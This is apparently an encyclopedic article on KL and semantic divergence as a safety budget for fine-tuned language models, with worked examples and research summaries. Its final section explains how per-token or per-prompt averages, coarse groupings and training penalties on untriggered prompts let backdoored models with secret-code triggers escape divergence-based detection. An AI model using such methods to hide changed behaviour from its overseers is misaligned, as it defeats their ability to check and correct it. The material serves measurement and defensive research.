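# Token-level and semantic divergence: measuring how far a model's outputs and plans have moved from a base model

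## What is compared when a model is measured against its base

Token-level and semantic divergence are two ways to measure how far a language model's behaviour has moved from that of an earlier model. Developers seldom release a model as it was when it first learned to predict text. They fine-tune it on example answers, train it further against a score, or run a procedure that picks the best of many attempts, and each of these steps changes the output. To measure the change, researchers compare the new model with a base model, a reference version whose behaviour they know and, at least for the purpose at hand, trust. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a quantity from information theory that compares two probability distributions. Some also want to use it as a safety limit, by forbidding any optimization that pushes the divergence past a fixed cap.

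Here, "base model" means whatever model the distance is measured from, though many people use the term for the raw network that comes out of pretraining. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the starting model is most often the one after instruction tuning (training on example questions and answers), and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

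### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and any text that follows it so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and then gives the end marker a probability of 0.5, it answers with just "Yes" 30% of the time.

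Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, which yields one distribution over all finite texts. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as such a distribution. A prompted model has one distribution for each prompt, and researchers report the divergence averaged over a collection of prompts.

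### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In words: draw outcomes from P, take the log of how much likelier each one is under P than under Q, and average.

Suppose a base model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and complies 10%, while a changed model does each half the time. Then KL(changed || base) is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree on every outcome.

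The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. (Logarithms to base 2 would give bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) If a model always produces one particular output, and its base model produces that output with probability q, the model's divergence from the base is exactly ln(1/q) nats. A divergence of 10 nats therefore corresponds to always producing an output that the base model produces about once in 22,000 tries.

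KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In the example above, KL(base || changed) is 0.37, and the two directions can differ far more than they do there. If the base model performs an action once in a million times and the changed model performs it half the time, KL(changed || base) is 6.2 nats, while KL(base || changed) is 0.69 and would barely change if the base model's rate dropped to one in a billion. KL(changed || base) reflects the new behaviour because it averages over what the changed model does, whereas KL(base || changed) averages over what the base model does, which almost never includes the action.

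This is why Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, regard KL(changed || base) as the safety-conscious choice, because as long as it stays small, very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base model stay very unlikely. It is also the usual choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalize it. It is also convenient to estimate, since this takes only samples from the model in training, which the training loop already generates.

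Papers on training call this direction the reverse KL. The opposite direction, the forward KL, is common in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, explain that the forward KL grows without bound when the student stops producing something the teacher still produces, so it pushes the student to cover the teacher's whole range. This suits imitation, but the forward KL is a weak check on new behaviour.

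KL also fails the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a trusted policy never takes a certain action, but a base model that imitates the policy takes it with a tiny probability. If the changed model is identical to the base model, KL(changed || base) is 0 nats and KL(trusted || base) is tiny, yet KL(changed || trusted) is infinite, because the changed model sometimes does what the trusted policy never does. A low KL from the base model is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the base model itself can be trusted.

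### The chain rule over tokens

The string KL is the KL divergence between two models' distributions over complete texts. Nobody can compute it for modern models by working through the definition, because the set of texts is infinite. A chain rule brings it within reach:

string KL = the expected value, over texts that the changed model writes, of Σₜ KL( changed's next-token distribution at position t || base's next-token distribution at position t ).

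*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between a changed model and its base over whole texts is a sum of next-token KL divergences. Each model's probability for a text is a product over tokens, so the log ratio of the two probabilities is a sum with one term per token. The term for position t depends only on the text up to and including that token, so the later tokens sum out when the term is averaged over the changed model's texts. This leaves, at each position, the KL between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over the beginnings that the changed model writes. The end marker counts as a token, so the proof also covers texts of different lengths.

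The token-level KLs from the changed model to the base add up to the string KL when each is weighted by how often the changed model produces the preceding text. Suppose the changed model opens with "Sure" 80% of the time and the base model 50%, and both otherwise open with "Sorry". The first position contributes 0.19 nats. If the models differ by 0.3 nats on the second token after "Sure" and not at all after "Sorry", the second position contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the total is 0.43. Weighting the second position by the base model's 50% would give 0.15 there and an incorrect total of 0.34. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) explains that in distillation, the forward KL adds up over texts sampled from the teacher and the reverse KL over texts sampled from the student.

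It is easy to mix up the two directions of KL in code. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that one popular training loss in effect sums the token-level KL(base || changed) along texts sampled from the changed model. The result equals neither KL(base || changed) nor KL(changed || base) over whole strings.

The simplest way to estimate the KL divergence is to sample texts from the changed model, compute the log ratio for each, and average the results. Amini and colleagues note that this estimate is noisy and can be negative, although the true value cannot. They instead compute the full next-token KL at each position of the sampled texts, where the simple method uses only the log ratio for the sampled token, and they prove that the variance is never higher.

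### Per token and in total

Suppose two models differ by only 0.01 nats at every position, about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. These differences add up under the chain rule, so the string KL over a 1,000-token answer is 10 nats.

Best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring model picks one, gives a sense of scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for its divergence from plain sampling. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

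So 0.01 and 10 can describe the same pair of models, and a KL figure means little unless we know whether it is per token or for the whole string. From here on, "per-token KL" is the string KL divided by the number of tokens, or the KL at a single position, and "total" is the string KL. For an agent that writes 100,000 tokens in a day, a total cap of 10 nats allows only 0.0001 nats per token, while a cap of 0.01 nats per token allows a total of 1,000 nats.

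### The outcome space is a choice

Anyone measuring how far a model has moved from its base has to choose an outcome space, the set of things that count as distinct outcomes. For example, suppose a user asks an AI agent with access to an office server, "The disk is full, please free up some space." Two models' responses to this request can be compared on at least five levels.

| Level | What counts as one outcome | Two different outcomes at this level |
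|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The next token at one position | "I" or "Sure" as the opening token |
| Text | The complete reply, character for character | "I'll delete the old logs." or "I will remove the outdated log files." |
| Meaning | What the reply says, in any wording | A proposal to delete old logs, or one to delete old backups |
| Plan carried out | The actions the agent takes | Checking each log's date before deleting it, or deleting the whole folder |
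| Result in the world | The state of affairs afterwards | Space is free and the audit records survive, or space is free and they are gone |

The two replies about logs are different texts with the same meaning. If the base model uses the first wording 90% of the time and the changed model uses it 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.51 nats over texts, as in the refusal example, and zero over meanings. By the data-processing inequality, grouping outcomes can lower the divergence but never raise it. A match at one level is also weak evidence of a match at the levels below it. "I'll clear out the old logs" may come before a careful deletion or a careless one, and the careless one does no harm if the folder held only old logs.

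Results are a special case because they depend on the model's environment as well as on the model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines policies and outcomes as separate sets, with an environment that assigns each policy a probability distribution over outcomes. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, the outcome is the stream of later requests, incoming data, and logs from tests and use, while the code the agent writes is part of the policy. The same code could be harmless in one company and ruinous in another, and comparing texts would not show the difference.

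### Why anyone wants a divergence budget

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high predicted scores. The reward model approximates human judgment imperfectly, and its errors are more likely to be large the further the language model moves from familiar text.

The standard way to limit divergence during training is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective as the expected reward minus β times KL(changed || base), where β sets the penalty per nat. The penalty is meant to keep the language from drifting, the reward model's errors from dominating, and earlier skills from disappearing. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) notes that penalizing the completed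 answer once is equivalent to penalizing each token, provided later tokens count as much as earlier ones. A divergence budget replaces the penalty with a hard limit, so training maximizes the reward while keeping the divergence to at most K nats.

The classic evidence comes from Gao and colleagues. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. As KL from the starting model grew, the score from the large reward model first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the score fitted d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient). On that curve, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL of the peak.

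Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a preset divergence budget, K, the consensus recipe and tie its size to the amount of human comparison data. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a policy within K nats of the base cannot raise expected quality by more than σ√(2K). The number of human comparisons, M, sets a second limit on improvement, which grows only with the square root of ln M. Once K is large enough for the two limits to be equal, more divergence brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimizing against the reward model's errors. A hundred times more comparisons would justify only about 4.6 extra nats.

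Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong goal about outcomes tends towards catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, if an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a code change accepted. Because serious harm takes competence, they argue for limiting how much competence the agent applies to its goal.

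*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent large training runs for reasoning dropped the KL penalty and did well. It also describes KL control as a last resort that limits the damage a faulty reward can do without repairing the reward. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty worked much like stopping training early. None of this is a reason not to limit the damage when the reward is known to be faulty, which is the situation a safety budget is for.

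A KL budget depends on KL tracking what people care about, which is open to two objections. Gao and colleagues briefly warned of both when they used KL. The first objection is that a small KL can accompany a large change of meaning. If the action described earlier goes from a probability of one in a million to one in two, and nothing else about the model changes, the total KL is 6.2 nats. Over a 1,000-token answer, that averages 0.006 nats per token, less than the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time.

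The second complaint is that rewording alone can produce a large divergence. A model that shifts its phrasing by 0.01 nats at every token but says the same things as before reaches 10 nats over the same 1,000 tokens. A total cap of 8 nats would block this model but allow the other one.

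## How divergence over texts splits into meaning and wording

Both objections arise because the string KL counts every change in the probability of a text, whether it affects what the model says or only how it says it. Once we decide which texts mean the same thing, an identity from information theory separates the two contributions exactly.

### Deriving the split

Suppose a function assigns every text to a meaning class, a group of texts that count as having the same meaning. The derivation works for any such function, crude or subtle, that gives each text exactly one class regardless of which model wrote it.

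Fix a prompt, and write changed(x) and base(x) for the two models' probabilities of answering it with text x. A class is as likely as all its texts together:

changed(c) = Σ changed(x), summed over the texts x in class c,

and likewise for base(c). Each model also has its own habits of phrasing within a class. Write changed(x | c) for changed(x) / changed(c), which is how often the changed model chooses text x on the occasions when it expresses meaning c. Because a text belongs to only one class, its probability is a product:

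changed(x) = changed(c) · changed(x | c), and base(x) = base(c) · base(x | c).

As with tokens, the log ratio is then a sum:

ln( changed(x) / base(x) ) = ln( changed(c) / base(c) ) + ln( changed(x | c) / base(x | c) ).

Now average both sides over the texts that the changed model writes. The left side becomes the string KL. The log ratio of the class probabilities is the same for every text in a class, so its average is the KL between the two distributions over classes, the meaning-level KL. The log ratio of the wordings takes two steps: averaging it within one class gives the KL between the two models' ways of phrasing that meaning, and averaging again over classes gives the wording term. The result is

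string KL = meaning-level KL + Σ changed(c) · KL( changed(x | c) || base(x | c) ), summed over the classes c.

The wording term weights each meaning class by the changed model's probability of that class, so a difference in phrasing counts in proportion to how often the changed model expresses that meaning. The identity also holds for KL(base || changed), with the base model's class probabilities as the weights.

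*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) derives this formula for comparing machine-written text with human text, where the classes are clusters of texts that a language model represents in similar ways. It is the same chain rule used to add up token-level KLs. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, which compares two distributions on one variable and then on another variable given the first. Here the first variable is the class and the second is the exact text. The sum is correct even though no model picks a meaning before it picks the words.

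*A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017) describes KL as the waste from encoding one language with a system optimized for another. If we send the changed model's answers in a code designed for the base model's, the string KL is the average number of extra nats per answer. If the code sends the meaning class first and then the wording, the meaning-level KL is the waste on the class and the wording term is the waste on the wording. The two add up to the string KL.

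The wording term is an average of KLs, so it can't be negative. The meaning-level KL is therefore at most the string KL, which is the data-processing inequality for groupings of texts.

### A worked example: two medicines

A user asks whether two medicines can be safely combined, and the correct answer is no. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that only four answers are possible, two that say no and two that say yes. Model P differs from the base model in its phrasing, and model R differs from it in the risk it poses.

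| | Base | Model P | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, don't take them together." | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| "You shouldn't combine them." | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| "Yes, that's fine." | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| "You can combine them." | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Chance of unsafe advice | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| String KL from the base | 0 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Meaning-level KL | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Wording term | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |

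For model P, the string KL is 0.97 · ln(0.97/0.49) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.49), which is 0.66 − 0.04, or 0.62. The two "yes" answers contribute nothing because their probabilities are the same as in the base. Model P's total probability of a "no" answer is 98%, the same as the base's, so its meaning-level KL is zero and all of the 0.62 comes from wording.

For model R, the string KL is 0.78 · ln(0.39/0.49) + 0.22 · ln(0.11/0.01), which is −0.18 + 0.53, or 0.35. The KL over the two meanings is 0.78 · ln(0.78/0.98) + 0.22 · ln(0.22/0.02), which is also 0.35 because the ratios are the same. All of model R's divergence is therefore a change of meaning, with unsafe advice rising from 2% to 22%.

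The less safe model has the smaller string KL. A cap of 0.5 nats on the string KL would reject model P, which is exactly as safe as the base, and accept model R, which gives unsafe advice eleven times as often. Measuring in the other direction makes the ranking worse, since KL(base || changed) is 1.57 for model P and 0.18 for model R.

Raising the cap enough to allow model P does not help, because it also allows models worse than R. By the data-processing inequality, a model within 0.35 nats of the base can answer yes at most 22% of the time, so model R is already as bad as its string KL allows. At 0.62 nats, the limit rises to about 31%.

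Most real changes affect both meaning and wording. Suppose a third model says yes as often as model R does but nearly always words its refusals the same way, with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.01 for the two ways of saying no. Its string KL is 0.84, of which 0.35 comes from meaning and 0.49 from wording.

The token-level KLs add up to the same totals, but they do not correspond to the meaning and wording parts. If each word counts as a token, the largest KL at any position for either model in the table is 1.27 nats, which occurs after the opening word "You". There the base continues with "shouldn't" 98% of the time and "can" 2% of the time, whereas model P does each half the time. The whole answer "You can combine them" has a probability of 1% in both, even though the rise in the dangerous continuation from 2% to 50% looks alarming, because model P opens with "You" only 2% of the time and the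 base does so half the time. Weighted by how often model P opens with "You", the position adds 0.03 nats to the total.

### When grouping loses nothing

The meaning-level KL equals the string KL when the wording term is zero, which happens when the two models phrase each meaning in the same proportions. The ratio changed(x) / base(x) must then be the same for all texts with the same meaning. In model R the ratio is 0.80 for both ways of saying no and 11 for both ways of saying yes, so the two KLs are equal. In model P the two ways of saying no have ratios of 1.98 and 0.02, so the meaning-level KL is smaller than the string KL.

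When this condition holds, statisticians call the class a sufficient statistic. Someone guessing which of the two models wrote an answer then does as well knowing only its class as reading it in full. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) credits Kullback and Leibler with proving that, for KL, equality holds in exactly these cases. A fine-tuned model would rarely meet the condition, since training that changes what a model says usually changes its phrasing too.

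The size of the wording term depends on how much the phrasing can change. *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) gives a bound for two groups. If the KL within one group is at most ε and within the other at most δ, the total KL is at most the KL between the groups plus the average of ε and δ, weighted by how often the changed distribution falls in each group. In the medicines example, the base uses its two wordings of each answer equally often, so the KL within each group is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and the string KL can exceed the meaning-level KL by no more than that.

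### Other divergences and imperfect graders

The data-processing inequality holds for all f-divergences, not only KL. Ali and Silvey, Csiszár, and Morimoto introduced this class independently in the 1960s, according to *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications* (2019). An f-divergence takes the ratio changed(x) / base(x) for each outcome, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the results using the base model's probabilities. Using t ln t for f gives KL. Other choices give the chi-squared divergence and the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

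*Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (2025) proves the inequality from convexity alone. A class's ratio, changed(c) / base(c), is the average of its texts' ratios, weighted by how often the base uses each wording. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function's values, so grouping texts into classes cannot increase the divergence. In model P, the two refusals' ratios of 1.98 and 0.02 average to 1, where f is zero, so no difference remains after grouping.

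Model P has a total variation distance of 0.48 over texts and zero over meanings, while model R has a distance of 0.20 over both. Switching from KL to total variation would therefore still rank the two models in the wrong order if the outcomes are texts.

Max-divergence, the largest log ratio over all outcomes, also obeys the inequality, because the ratio for a meaning is an average of the ratios for its texts, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. For model P, max-divergence is 0.68 over texts and zero over meanings. For model R, it is ln 11, or 2.40, over both, so text-level max-divergence does put the dangerous model further away. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves the inequality for the whole family of Rényi divergences, which includes KL at order 1 and max-divergence at order infinity.

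The condition for equality depends on f. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) shows that when f is strictly convex, merging outcomes with different ratios lowers the divergence. Total variation has a piecewise linear f, so merging such outcomes can leave it unchanged. Suppose model R gave its two "yes" answers probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02. Their ratios to the base would be 20 and 2, yet the total variation distance would still be 0.20 over both texts and meanings.

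The inequality also holds for mappings that involve chance, which is useful because a person or model sorting answers by meaning will sometimes get one wrong. Van Erven and Harremoës explain that if the same random procedure labels both models' answers, the pair of text and label diverges exactly as much as the text alone, and discarding the text cannot increase the divergence.

Suppose a grader mislabels one answer in ten, whether the correct label is "yes" or "no". The grader would record "yes" for 27.6% of model R's answers and 11.6% of the base's, and the KL between the labels would be 0.09 nats, about a quarter of the true meaning-level KL. Model R has not changed its wording, so the remaining 0.25 nats or so is a change of meaning that the grader's mistakes have hidden. With an imperfect grader, subtracting the label-level KL from the string KL therefore overestimates the wording term.

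This guarantee requires grading both models' answers in the same way. A grader who knows which model wrote each answer and judges the changed model more harshly can make the labels diverge even when the two models' answers have the same distribution. A finite sample can also do this by chance, because the inequality holds for the true probabilities but not necessarily for estimates of them.

The exact sum, unlike the inequality, is special to KL. Leinster proves that any measure of divergence between two distributions must be a constant multiple of KL if it splits in this way, is zero for identical distributions, ignores the order in which outcomes are listed, and meets a mild technical condition. The constant sets the unit, such as nats or bits. The zero condition is needed because cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, meets the other conditions but is not a multiple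 of KL.

Other measures may split differently. Leinster gives a chain rule for a related family, the q-logarithmic relative entropies, in which the weight on each class depends on both models' probabilities. For q = 2, which is the chi-squared divergence, the weight on the "yes" class in model R would be 0.22² / 0.02, or 2.42, compared with 0.22 under KL. A change in how R phrases "yes" would then count 11 times as much, because the base rarely expresses that meaning.

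Max-divergence does not split into a sum of averages, because it depends only on the largest probability ratio. The third model, which combined model R's unsafe advice with a favourite refusal, has a string KL of 0.84, compared with 0.35 for model R. Both models have a max-divergence of ln 11, because the change in the refusals is too small to affect the largest ratio.

### Finer and coarser groupings

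Splitting meaning classes into smaller ones can raise the meaning-level KL but never lower it. The same identity applies because each original class is a group of smaller ones. The KL over the finer classes therefore equals the KL over the coarser ones, plus the expected KL between the two models' distributions over the finer classes within each coarse class.

Model P's meaning-level KL depends on how the classes are drawn. "No, don't take them together" is a prohibition, while "You shouldn't combine them" could pass for advice. If both sentences are in one class, the meaning-level KL is zero. If they are in separate classes, model P has gone from prohibiting half the time to prohibiting 97% of the time, and its meaning-level KL is the full 0.62 nats, even though each sentence's probability is the same under either grouping. Whether those 0.62 nats are wording or meaning depends on whether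 patients would act differently on the two sentences, which can't be determined from the models.

This split can be repeated through many levels. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) apply a similar decomposition to artificial languages whose grammars contain smaller grammars. They show that the KL between such a language and a model learning it breaks down into contributions from the smallest grammars. When they tracked these contributions in small transformers, the models learned all the parts in parallel rather than mastering the simple ones first.

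The meaning-level KL equals the string KL when every text is its own class, and is zero for any two models when all texts share one class. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the string KL is the least upper bound of the KLs that finite groupings can give. A cap on the string KL therefore also caps the meaning-level KL for every grouping, including ones nobody has thought of, which is the best argument for measuring over texts. But such a cap forbids a great deal of harmless rephrasing.

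The number of classes in a grouping doesn't reliably indicate how much of the divergence it reveals. Suppose we sort the four answers by whether they open with "You" or with a plain yes or no. This makes two classes, as sorting by meaning does. Model R now has a KL of zero, since it opens with "You" half the time, as the base does, and model P has a KL of 0.60. Sorting by meaning ranks the two models in the opposite order, and neither grouping is a refinement of the other.

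Teixidó-Bonfill (2022), in *Data processing makes POVMs coarser and observational entropies larger*, develops the corresponding idea for measurements in physics. One measurement is coarser than another if processing the other's outcomes, possibly with added randomness, can reproduce the first one's statistics for every state of the system. A coarser measurement never extracts more information than the finer one. If neither measurement is coarser than the other, this result does not rank them, and the same is true of groupings of texts.

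A grouping can also be too coarse for its purpose. A monitor that sorts replies into "answers the question" and "declines to answer" puts all four replies about the medicines in one class, so model R would show no divergence. Automatic groupings can miss differences that are harder to predict. For example, deleting every "a", "an" and "the" hardly affected the cluster-based scores that Pimentel and colleagues tested.

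Putting two phrasings of the same advice in separate meaning classes adds divergence that does not matter, which may block a harmless model. Putting safe and unsafe advice in the same class removes divergence that does matter, so a budget defined on those classes would let any amount of the unsafe advice through.

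## How a small divergence can go with a large change in behaviour

Researchers keep finding models whose next-token predictions almost match the base model's but whose behaviour does not. The data-processing inequality seems to rule out a large change in meaning when the KL is small, because two models within 0.1 nats of each other over whole texts are also within 0.1 nats over any grouping of those texts by meaning.

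The inequality still holds in these cases because the small figure is usually not the string KL for the prompt in question. It may be an average over tokens or over prompts, or a sum along texts that the changed model would hardly ever write. Even a correctly measured string KL can mislead, because KL limits rare events only loosely. With a total KL of 1 nat, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model can happen almost one time in ten under the changed model.

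### Averages over tokens

Dividing the string KL by the number of tokens spreads one big change over the whole answer. For the action whose probability rose from one in a million to one in two, the KL averaged 0.006 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. If an agent makes the same single change during a 100,000-token run, the average falls to 0.00006. The average also depends on the tokenizer, since one that cuts text into smaller pieces gives a lower per-token figure for the same total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "2024" can take anywhere from one to four tokens, and that some training systems divide the KL by sequence length.

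*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines how the changes made by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards are spread over an answer. In this kind of training, a program checks each answer, typically to a maths problem, and the result serves as the reward. The team compared their main base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two trained versions, one trained with DAPO, a recipe with no KL penalty, and one trained with SimpleRL, which stays closer to the base. The trained models answered problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and the team compared each model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position.

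They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. A model trained instead on example answers differed from the base at many more positions.

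To test whether the few changed positions mattered, the researchers had one model write an answer while the other supplied the token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. After a set number of swaps, the first model finished the answer alone. The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to bring the base model to the trained model's accuracy, or the trained model back to the base model's. The counts exclude swaps where both models would have written the same token.

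| Model writing the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | under 8.5% |
| Base | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base | 29 (5%) | 26% | under 8.3% |

Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a reader, and the base model's choices were mostly sensible. The trained models also rarely favoured tokens that were improbable under the base model. At the positions that changed most, the DAPO model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, and its base probability was below 1% only about 5% of the time. Replacing about 13 tokens per answer with the SimpleRL model's choices raised the base model's score on the 2025 competition from 5% to over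 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own score.

The total KL here is at least 11 nats, so this result does not show that a tiny KL can transform a model. When the base model reached 44%, the DAPO model was supplying about 410 tokens per answer, including those on which the two agreed. The mixture matches the base at every other position, so by the chain rule its total KL from the base is the sum of the KLs at those 410 positions. Each had a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.08, which implies a KL of at least 0.027 nats and gives the 11-nat minimum. The total is probably above 100 nats, since for small differences KL is about four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A cap of 10 nats on total KL would have blocked this change, whereas a report that most positions hardly moved would make it look minor.

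A few tokens can matter this much because a language model conditions on what it has already written. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured the effect within GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had the model answer 30 questions from each of seven tasks once, with tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing. At every token of each answer, they listed the alternatives that the model gave a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each one. A second model extracted the final answers, and this gave the distribution of final answers from every point in the text. The method used about a million tokens per question.

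A statistical test then found at least one sudden jump in that distribution in 63% of the questions in a letter puzzle, 43% of a set of exam questions and 27% of a set of school maths problems, but in only 7% of the stories and none of the coin-flip puzzles. The researchers also estimated the model's chance of finishing an answer without drawing a token that shifts the likely outcome a long way, which averaged between 13% and 33% depending on the task.

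Some of these forks are easy to understand. One question depended on identifying an actress, and the correct answer was the likeliest outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" rather than "Robin" and almost all the probability moved to a wrong answer. Others look trivial. In a maths problem, an opening parenthesis made $3,528 the likeliest final answer, while the word "by" in the same place made it $504. (The correct answer was 21.)

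A model's behaviour can change a lot while its average divergence per token stays small, if the change is concentrated at a token that determines what follows. Suppose the base model takes a certain branch at that token 5% of the time, and a changed model takes it half the time and otherwise continues just as the base would. The KL divergence at that token is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.95), or 0.83 nats, and it is zero at every later token. Over 1,000 tokens the average is 0.0008 nats, although the outcome that branch leads to has become ten times as common.

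A single token can also change the answer in models newer than GPT-3.5. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, give examples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one, a boy invites four friends to his birthday party and the children share 75 cookies. After the words "There are 4 friends", the model's most likely next token was a comma, and it went on to divide by four. With "invited" in place of the comma, it counted the boy as well and got the right answer, 15. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branches a model's reasoning at selected tokens. On AIME 2024, 83% of the branching points came right after or in the middle of a key reasoning step, and the tokens there were mostly small mathematical symbols.

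An uncertain token need not be a fork, however. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one long chain of reasoning by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and estimates the chance of a correct final answer at each line break. The chance varied between 62% and 100% during about the first quarter of the chain, while the model set up a calculation, made a mistake in it and corrected it. After that it stayed at 100%. Six of the ten places where the next token was most uncertain were in this later part, where the uncertainty was about wording. A change of 0.83 nats there would not have changed the answer, but it would add as much to a per-token average as the same change at a fork.

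### Averages over prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. If a model is 10 nats from its base on one prompt in 1,000 and identical to it on all the others, the average is 0.01 nats. The data-processing inequality holds for this average too, but a small average doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour on the rare prompt. The test set may not contain such a prompt. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing a type that occurs once in 1,000, and it will practically never include a particular password.

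It is easy to build a model like this on purpose. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small modifications to language models, each adding a favourite topic meant to appear only after a secret code. One modified Qwen3-8B compared language models to basketball stars if the user's message began with the right code, and answered normally otherwise. The researchers asked such models 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess the hidden topic from the replies. The guesses scored 1.38 on a 5-point scale. A method that trains a model to describe its own fine-tuning scored 4.76 on the same task, so the information was in the weights even though ordinary conversation did not reveal it.

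Fine-tuning often leaves traces on ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted hidden behaviours in a 4-billion-parameter model and found that a plain comparison of output probabilities with the base detected them as well as any other method they tried. When they trained the same behaviours with a penalty for moving away from the base on prompts without the behaviours' trigger, the comparison largely failed. A KL penalty on ordinary prompts is a penalty of this kind, so if a developer trains with one, a low KL on those prompts is weak evidence about any others.

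### Texts that the changed model would not write

The chain rule gives the string KL only if the token-level KLs are summed over texts written by the changed model. It is often easier to use existing texts, such as a standard dataset or the base model's own answers, but these seldom include contexts where the changed model behaves in new ways.

Suppose the changed model begins an answer with an unusual word 5% of the time and the base model does so 0.1% of the time. After that word the two models differ by 20 nats over the rest of the answer, and after any other word they don't differ at all. The first position contributes 0.15 nats. Along the changed model's texts, the rest of the answer contributes 0.05 × 20, or 1 nat, for a total of 1.15. Along the base model's texts, the rest of the answer contributes 0.001 × 20, or 0.02 nats, for a total of 0.17. A sample of a few hundred of the base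 model's answers would probably not contain the unusual word, so even the 0.02 would be missing from the estimate.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* uses such a shortcut, replacing the exact string KL with a simpler quantity that is easier to compute. It does so because the changed model's own texts shift as the model changes. Training against the exact KL has to account for that shift, and the estimates can be very noisy.

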